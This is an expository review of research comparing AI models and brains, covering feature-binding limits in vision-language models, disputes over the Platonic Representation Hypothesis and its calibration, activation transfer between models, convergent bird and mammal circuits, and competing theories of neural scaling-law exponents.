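In October 2025 Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, still found capacity limits in advanced models when a search required combining features. Wick's tests of June 2026 suggest that the best models have largely overcome this limit, at least in simple displays. With 32 letters, the models found a red T among red Ls and black Ts with the following accuracy:

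| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Since the answer was yes or no, GPT-4o was either guessing or always giving the same answer. Each figure comes from only 50 images, so small differences mean little.

GPT-5.5 seems to have succeeded by reasoning longer. When the target was present, it wrote about five more reasoning tokens for each added letter. When all the letters were black and the T was absent, it wrote about 80 tokens for 4 letters and 422 for 32. But in the search for a red T, its reasoning grew faster with added letters when the target was present, whereas people's search times grow faster when it is absent. Wick suggests that the model may use its reasoning to confirm a target it has found.

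Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to reconcile with the theory. It searched for a black T among black Ls and answered correctly every time, even with 32 letters, though it wrote only three or four tokens per image. The letters all have the same colour and consist of the same two strokes, so people seem to need to attend to them one at a time, but Opus apparently did the task with almost no written steps. In another task, it had to confirm that there was no tilted bar among vertical ones, and it was right in only 51 of 100 cases. This failure isn't a binding error, because a tilted bar differs from the others in a single feature.

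Wick also found that both frontier models counted well, but no image contained more than four targets, so the result doesn't show whether these models can count past the point where earlier ones failed.

Campbell and colleagues had predicted that further training on scenes with several objects could fix the problem only if the models stopped using shared features, which would make them worse at generalising. Wick's results don't show whether this is right, because the experiments didn't measure how well the models generalised. But the results make it unlikely that a limit of about five objects applies to all vision-language models.

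### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derived a mathematical trade-off that they say applies "irrespectively of scale or architecture". In their model, a system sees two items and then a third, the probe, and picks whichever of the first two is more similar to it. An item counts as similar if it lies within a certain distance of the probe. If both items or neither count as similar, the system guesses. Let b be the probability that a randomly chosen item lies within that distance of the probe.

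In the identification test, the probe is a copy of one of the items. The other item also counts as similar with probability b, and the system then guesses wrongly half the time. In the generalisation test, the probe is new and the system must pick the closer item. It certainly succeeds if exactly one item is within range, which has probability 2b(1 − b), and otherwise it guesses. The success rates are therefore

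$$p_{\text{identify}} = 1 - \frac{b}{2}, \qquad p_{\text{generalise}} = \frac12 + b - b^2 .$$

When b is close to zero, identification is almost perfect and generalisation is no better than chance. At b = 1/2, where generalisation is best, both rates are 75 percent. With n items, the identification rate becomes

$$\frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb},$$

which at b = 1/2 is 39 percent for five items and 20 percent for ten. Reducing b to 0.01 raises identification among ten items to 96 percent, but generalisation is then only 18 percent.

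The proof assumes nothing about architecture, but it does assume that similarity is all or nothing and that the system guesses when items tie. Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network, and the similarity it learned fell gradually with distance. By their formula for that case, a system can reach about 81 percent on both tests with two items. If similarity fell steadily over the whole range and the system always picked the most similar item, it would get both tests right, apart from errors due to limited precision. Nurisso and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't cover representations built from parts, such as a colour and a shape. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that reusing such parts limits how many objects a system can process at once.

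The argument about colours and shapes has these premises:

- Different objects use the same units.
- The system processes the objects at the same time.
- Nothing in the combined activity marks which features belong together.

Pointing avoids the second premise. A system can avoid the first by giving each object its own set of units, called a slot, and applying the same weights to every slot. It then has to learn about red only once to represent it in several slots. With ten properties of ten values each, 15 slots would take 1,500 units, compared with 10 billion for separate combinations. Campbell and colleagues note that slots have greatly improved visual reasoning in smaller networks without processing objects one at a time, but that nobody had yet used them at the scale of large vision-language models. They suggest that this solution may be available only to artificial systems, since a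 brain has no obvious way of copying what one group of neurons has learned to another.

Other codes avoid the third premise. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, mention several, including neurons that fire in step when their features belong together. Another method combines lists of numbers. Suppose each colour and shape has its own random list of 1,000 entries, each 1 or −1. The system joins an object's colour to its shape by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, then adds together the resulting lists for all the objects. Because every entry multiplied by itself is 1, multiplying the total by the list for red gives the list for the red object's shape, plus some noise from the other objects.

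With ten objects of different colours, the correct shape scores about 1,000 when matched against this result, while wrong shapes usually score within 200 of zero. With lists of 50 entries, the correct shape scores about 50 and wrong ones often come within 20 or 30 of that, so mistakes are common. Longer lists therefore allow more objects, even though every object reuses the same features. However, reading out all the shapes at once requires a separate copy of the decoding step for each object.

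Memory alone doesn't explain a limit of four or five objects. Recording one of 15 colours and one of 15 shapes takes less than 8 bits, so ten objects take at most 79 bits, far less than a large network or a brain can store. It is plausible that a system that reuses features needs more hardware or more time to handle more objects, which is a weaker form of the general claim. How many objects it can handle at once depends on how it encodes them and on its size.

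### Could the training data explain the resemblance?

People produced most of the text and captions that vision-language models learn from, so the models' resemblance to people could come partly from the data. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give a counting example in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. When asked how many letters were in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 percent if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. Small numbers are also more common than large ones, which may have contributed to the drop in accuracy above five objects. But the frequency of numbers doesn't explain why models counted varied objects better than identical ones, because the right answers were the same in both cases.

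Models probably didn't copy their binding errors from people, since someone writing a caption has time to look at the picture. Captions could still cause such errors indirectly. A model can match a photograph of a yellow banana beside a red fire engine to its caption without knowing which colour belongs to which object, because red bananas and yellow fire engines are less common. Training then does little to teach binding. If this is the main cause, the limit is one of learnability, and training on images in which all combinations are equally common might remove it.

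In *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, Sathe, Pavlick and Frank examine whether working memory capacity depends on what the brain can learn to manage, as well as on its anatomy. If it does, people and models could fail at similar numbers of objects for different reasons.

Nurisso and colleagues trained a small network only on artificial points on a line or a circle. As training continued, it became better at identification and worse at generalisation, which is evidence that this trade-off can arise without human-made data. But the network never had to join a colour to a shape, so we can't infer from it how much of the larger models' trouble with binding came from their captions.

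## What recurs across different networks and brains

When very different systems keep arriving at the same solution, the nature of the problem is probably part of the reason, and the solution's weaknesses may apply to any system that solves the problem this way. But systems can also resemble each other because they learned from the same data, engineers trained them in the same way, or they inherited the same parts. Vision-language models, for example, may make some human-like mistakes because they learned from human-made data.

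Some limits of eyes come from a particular design, and others come from physics. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses evolved a similar eye separately, with the fibres behind the retina, and have no blind spot. A biologist who had studied only vertebrates might wrongly conclude, from tens of thousands of species, that every eye with a lens must have one. Light also spreads out as it passes through a pupil, so a small pupil can't resolve very fine detail. This limit comes from physics and applies to both kinds of eye and to cameras.

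A large number of similar cases is therefore weak evidence if the cases aren't independent. Suppose that each of n measurements has a correlation ρ with every other. Their average is then only as informative as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With a correlation of 0.5, 36 language models are worth about two independent ones, and adding thousands more would never bring the number above two.

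### Comparing two networks

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, called its representation of the input. Researchers compare two networks by checking whether they represent the same inputs as similar, such as whether both represent a spaniel as more similar to a wolf than to a bus. Comparing the lists entry by entry would be meaningless, because they may have different lengths and the third entry in one has no particular connection to the third entry in the other.

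In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are likewise treated as partial views of the same world. If the hypothesis is right, any sufficiently capable learner should end up with much the same representation, whatever its architecture.

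The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair, the researchers found the images nearest to the image in a vision model and the captions nearest to the caption in a language model, then counted how many of these neighbours belonged to the same pairs. With k neighbours for each of n pairs, the score is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

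where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of neighbours of pair i in the two models. If k is 10 and the models have three neighbours in common on average, the overlap is 30 percent. Unrelated models would score k/(n − 1), or about 1 percent. The overlap increased with the capability of the language model.

Neighbour overlap is a local measure because it compares only the few inputs nearest to each input. A common global measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it tabulates how similar every input is to every other, then scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1.

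### Correcting for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on such measures without having more in common. One cause is width, the number of entries in each list. An input is always similar to itself, but when there are many dimensions, unrelated inputs have almost no similarity. The tables of two wide networks therefore both have large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, whatever the networks have learned. The chance level of CKA is roughly the number of dimensions over which the representations are spread, divided by the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.02 for 20 dimensions and 0.2 for 200.

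Depth also raises similarity scores. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. The best of 1,024 chance results tends to be higher than the best of 144.

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, and again took the best match over all layers. They repeated this many times and found the score τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceeded. The calibrated score is

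$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. For example, an original score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Video models gave a similar result, although only the larger ones showed a clear increase in neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but found little evidence that they converge on distances. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours.

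### A dispute about the correction

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, the share of links shared by two models' trees still generally increased with capability. The increase was weaker when the links' lengths also had to match.

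A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned how global the tree measure is in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. If one of these links were missing, adding it would create a loop containing a longer link from the same input, which could then be removed to shorten the tree. In the models they studied, about 88 percent of the links shared by two trees were nearest-neighbour links, so the measure mostly counts nearest neighbours. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that they increased with model size.

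They also disputed the correction of CKA. Chance levels differ between layers, and after shuffling, the best match tends to come from the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer that produced the original score. Suppose the best score is 0.30 for a small model and 0.36 for a large one. If the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.22, the calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.18, so the large model now scores lower. But if the large model's best match is in a layer with a threshold of 0.10, calibrating that layer alone gives 0.29, and the large model still scores higher.

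Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means CKA always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibrating CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend, and larger models in a family tend to be both wider and deeper.

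Even the local result depends on how the data are processed before measurement. In the BLOOMZ family, neighbour overlap at the middle layer had a trend of 0.84 when the researchers first clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, and −0.92 when they did not.

### How fine the agreement is

The measured overlap between models also depends on the number of inputs. Among 1,000 varied photographs, the ten nearest to one of a spaniel may be other dogs, but among a million they may all be spaniels on beaches, so two models have to agree on much finer distinctions to select the same ten. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 while still counting ten neighbours, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 9.1 to 0.85 percent. This was still about 14 times the chance level, but the models disagreed about nearly all the closest neighbours.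 *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 paper, had found a similar drop and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed roughly constant.

The overlap fell less between models that had more in common. Over the same range of sizes, the measured trends imply a typical fall of about 90 percent between vision and language models, 60 percent between different vision models, and only 4 percent between copies of one language model that had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights. Detailed agreement between models may therefore come more from similar architecture and training data than from learning about the same world.

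Training methods can also make networks agree. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input into a short code, from which a decoder reconstructs the input. If a network stretches the code in some direction, its decoder can undo the stretch, so accurate reconstruction doesn't determine the distances between codes. In their experiment, two networks trained by ordinary gradient descent never agreed on these distances to within the chosen tolerance, however much data they had. When trained with weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, the networks agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The kind of data was the same in both cases, and the networks agreed because of a penalty that engineers had chosen.

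### Moving a state from one model to another

If two networks represent the world in the same way, it should be possible to move an internal state from one to the other. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried this with four small, openly available models. He trained a separate network to translate one model's middle-layer representation of a question into another's. For each new question, he checked whether the translated state was closer to the second model's own representation of that question than to its representations of 19 others. For three pairs of ordinary language models, it was 45 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. For FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the translation did no better than chance.

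Next, he inserted the translated state into the second model as it generated up to 25 tokens from only the prompt "Answer:". An attempt counted as a success if the text's representation was closest to that of the original question. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 attempts succeeded, and none did when he inserted a state from the wrong question. Neither transfer into Mistral-7B ever succeeded, although translation into Mistral had worked at least as well in the matching test.

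Even the successful texts rarely answered the question. Given a state from a question about the square of 9, the model calculated a triangle's area, and given one from a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The model seems to have received some information about the topic, but not the question itself.

This is weak evidence for a common internal language. The successful result is only just statistically significant, and the 30 attempts are not fully independent because they came from ten questions tried three times each. AI agents directed by the paper's sole author ran the experiments and analysed the results. The failures don't refute convergence in larger models either, but they show that similar representations aren't necessarily interchangeable.

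Cárdenas Piepereit also found that the choice of measure can change whether training appears to make two models more or less similar. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA fell from about 0.8 before training to 0.01 after it, while neighbour overlap rose from about 5 percent to between 18 and 30 percent. He attributes the low CKA of the trained models to a few extremely large values that dominate the comparison.

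### Networks and human brains

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with the brains of people looking at photographs. The brain data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity. The 594 vision models processed images, and the 36 language models processed captions. The researchers used CKA to compare each model's layers with many brain regions.

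Models that did better on standard tests matched the brain more closely. The correlation between test scores and similarity to the brain was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so a linear fit to test scores accounts for 79 and 28 percent of the variation in similarity. The pattern was nearly the same for each person. Shen and colleagues followed two model families through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before test scores did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability.

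The evidence does not show that brain-like representations are necessary for good performance. They could form before a network performs well without being needed for it. Showing that they are necessary would require preventing them from forming and finding that performance suffers.

Better language models are often wider, and CKA's chance level rises with the number of dimensions a representation uses, so width could account for part of the correlation unless the analysis removes this effect. Recalculating the results with neighbour overlap, or with a version of CKA whose chance level is zero, would show how much of the correlation remains. Many of the models also have nearly the same design and training data, so they aren't independent of each other.

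Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, attribute such similarities to constraints that people and models share. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but it can't see red. Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's senses, body, goals and resources determine its representations, so two systems have similar representations where these constraints overlap, and neither has the one correct representation of reality.

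On this account, today's models resemble human brains partly because people take the training photographs, choose what to photograph and name the categories. Some network designs also borrow from biology, for example by processing an image in stages. Studies that compare people only with such models can't establish whether a shared representation is universal or specific to humans.

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about how systems will differ. If all capable systems approach a single optimum, the remaining differences should be mostly errors that vary from system to system. Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences are instead systematic and useful. Bogong moths have neurons that respond to the positions of the stars, which helps them navigate at night. Learning to read gives people a brain region specialised for written words. Many vision networks recognise objects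 mainly by texture, while people rely more on shape. Bosch and colleagues also cite evidence that better performance doesn't always make a network more similar to the brain, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of Shen and colleagues' conclusion.

Systematic differences between existing systems don't rule out convergence among much more capable ones. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a bigger brain and more experience would come to represent the world as people do, but nobody can run that experiment. Their hypothesis also allows for some universal representations. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can all reveal a solid obstacle, for example, so any animal that moves may need to represent one. The hypothesis would be easy to defend if researchers could always find a shared or differing constraint to fit a result afterward. They could test it by specifying the constraints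 in advance, for instance by training networks on bat calls or smells and predicting which animals' brains those networks will resemble.

### Circuits that evolved twice

Birds and mammals offer a comparison without shared training data. Their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago. Crows and parrots can solve problems that many mammals cannot, although birds have no neocortex, the layered sheet of tissue that mammals use for much of their thinking. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether the two groups inherited their advanced circuits from that ancestor or evolved them separately.

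In a February 2025 paper in *Science*, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues traced when and where neurons form in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals have sensory circuits with similar connections and functions, but the neurons at corresponding points in the circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain. This suggests that birds and mammals evolved these similar circuits separately.

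Zaremba and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which suppress other cells' activity, were similar across the groups. But in many regions, the excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, had diverged. Similar circuits thus seem to have evolved from a mixture of old and new types of neuron.

The repeated circuit is better evidence for a general principle than a similarity between two language models, because selection acted on the two lineages separately for hundreds of millions of years. But their common ancestor already had neurons, synapses, inhibitory and excitatory cells, and a pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the neocortex developed. Both lineages also had to control bodies that find food, avoid predators and reproduce. The circuit may therefore be a good solution for any intelligent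 system, or only for an animal that has to build its intelligence from neurons.

Systems built from the same kind of parts can share limits that come from those parts. Birds and mammals both have slow neurons, which limit how many consecutive steps their brains can fit into half a second. Finding that limit in a thousand species of each would not show that it applies to a silicon chip.

### Why more data brings smaller gains

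In machine learning, the regularity that recurs most exactly is the scaling law. As researchers train language models on more data, the average error in predicting the next token, called the loss, falls along a curve of roughly this form:

$$L(P) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} .$$

P is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The coefficient A determines the size of the excess, which is the loss above L∞, and the exponent α determines how quickly it falls as data increases. Halving the excess takes 8 times as much data if α is 1/3, and about 136 times as much if α is 0.141. Similar curves describe the effect of making models larger.

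If every learner had the same exponent, scaling laws would be a strong candidate for a general limit. Two papers give different explanations of where the exponent comes from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues derive it from two properties of the training text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026).

One property is how fast the statistical connection between tokens weakens with distance. The word "king" makes "queen" more likely a few words later, and slightly more likely even many words later. Suppose that at a distance of n tokens the strength of such connections is proportional to n^(−β). The random error in an estimate based on P tokens is proportional to P^(−1/2). A learner can detect a connection only if it is stronger than this error, so the longest useful distance n* satisfies

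$$(n^*)^{-\beta} \sim P^{-1/2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad n^* \sim P^{1/(2\beta)} .$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Suppose that the best possible loss for a learner that uses the previous n tokens exceeds L∞ by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). Replacing n by n* gives

$$L(P) - L_\infty \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

The exponent is therefore γ/(2β). For TinyStories, a collection of AI-written short stories, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Ten times as much text then makes the useful context about 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by about 35 percent.

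| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, from Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the predictions by training transformers modelled on GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch. On both texts, the measured exponents matched the predictions within statistical uncertainty over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths will coincide after suitable rescaling, and they largely did.

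The agreement is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters, but the test isn't completely independent, because the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Counting every long sequence in a text would have taken far too much data. A different kind of network, Mamba, and a method based on counting sequences gave similar estimates, which makes it more likely that γ describes the text itself. The experiments reached useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and process inputs of more than 100,000.

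### Exponents from the learner

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, instead attribute the exponents to mechanisms in the model and its training, which they think depend little on the details of the text. Their formula is

$$L - L_0 = a\,\tau^{-1/3} + b\,m^{-1} + c\,\ell^{-1},$$

where L₀ is the loss that can't be removed, τ measures training time, m is the network's width and ℓ is its number of layers. The coefficients are a, b and c.

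The three exponents have different causes. A language model uses softmax to turn its scores into probabilities. As its predictions become more confident, the corrections it receives in training shrink and learning slows. Liu and Gore derive the exponent of 1/3 from this slowdown. A network also represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and added width reduces the overlap. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the resulting error falls at the same rate. Added depth reduces error because the layers seem to make similar small corrections, and their partly independent errors average out.

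If a model sees each piece of text only once, the amount of data grows roughly in proportion to training time, so the exponent for data is also 1/3. The number of weights N is about 12m²ℓ, where m is the network's width and ℓ is its depth. The best ratio of width to depth is constant, so N grows as m³ and the error from width and depth falls as N^(−1/3). Liu and Gore estimate the best ratio at about 64, but any ratio between 20 and 180 increases the reducible loss by less than 5 percent. This would explain why researchers have found that a model's shape matters little.

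The formula fits published results from three families of transformers, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. For Chinchilla, the original estimate of the data exponent was 0.28 and a later reanalysis gave 0.37, on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore excluded some models with too little training because they expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained ones. The Pythia models cover too few widths and depths to test their exponents well. Liu and Gore present their claim as a hypothesis that needs further verification.

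### What each theory predicts for a new design

An exponent of 0.14 or 0.19 is well below 1/3, but the two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited by the amount of text. Liu and Gore think the largest models are limited by the number of training steps, and that repeating good data might help as much as finding more. The estimated exponent also depends on how much of the loss researchers treat as irreducible.

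Experiments on new texts and designs could help to separate the theories:

| Change | Cagnetta and colleagues | Liu and Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Text with a different γ/(2β) | The exponent changes | Only the coefficients change |
| New deep network that keeps softmax, overlapping features and similar layers | Same exponent if it quickly learns to use the context available to it | Same exponents, new coefficients |
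| Deep network without softmax | Same exponent if it quickly learns to use the context available to it | The exponent for training time could change |
| Shallow network or simple counting of word sequences | A smaller exponent | Outside the theory |

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that state-space models and convolutional networks, which combine nearby inputs in the same way at every position, may share the transformer's exponent. But they mention an artificial language on which convolutional networks learned faster than their theory predicts for transformers. Liu and Gore calculate that the error could fall with depth ℓ as 1/ℓ³ if layers worked together to follow a smooth transformation, so using depth differently might improve the exponent a lot.

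Two learners with the same exponent aren't necessarily equally good. With an exponent of 1/3, a learner whose coefficient is half as large needs only an eighth of the data to reach the same excess loss. An architecture could therefore greatly reduce the need for data without changing the exponent.

The tests of both theories used transformers that learn to predict text, and neither paper measured scaling in animals, people, or machines that choose their own experiences. A child hears far less language than a large model reads, but also sees, moves, asks questions and sleeps. Nobody has a comparable loss curve for a child's brain, so it is unknown whether one would follow a power law.

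Theory gives a reason to doubt that every learner will always be limited to exponents below 1. If a program of K bits could predict text as well as possible, Solomonoff induction would have a total excess loss of at most about K bits over any amount of text. Its average excess loss over P tokens would be at most about K/P, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 1/3, the total excess loss would grow without limit.

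Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and it also might not predict well with the amount of text that exists. If K were a trillion bits, its excess loss could still average one bit per token over the first trillion tokens. Today's slow improvement could therefore reflect a shortage of data that any learner would face, even if the same power law can't continue indefinitely for every learner.
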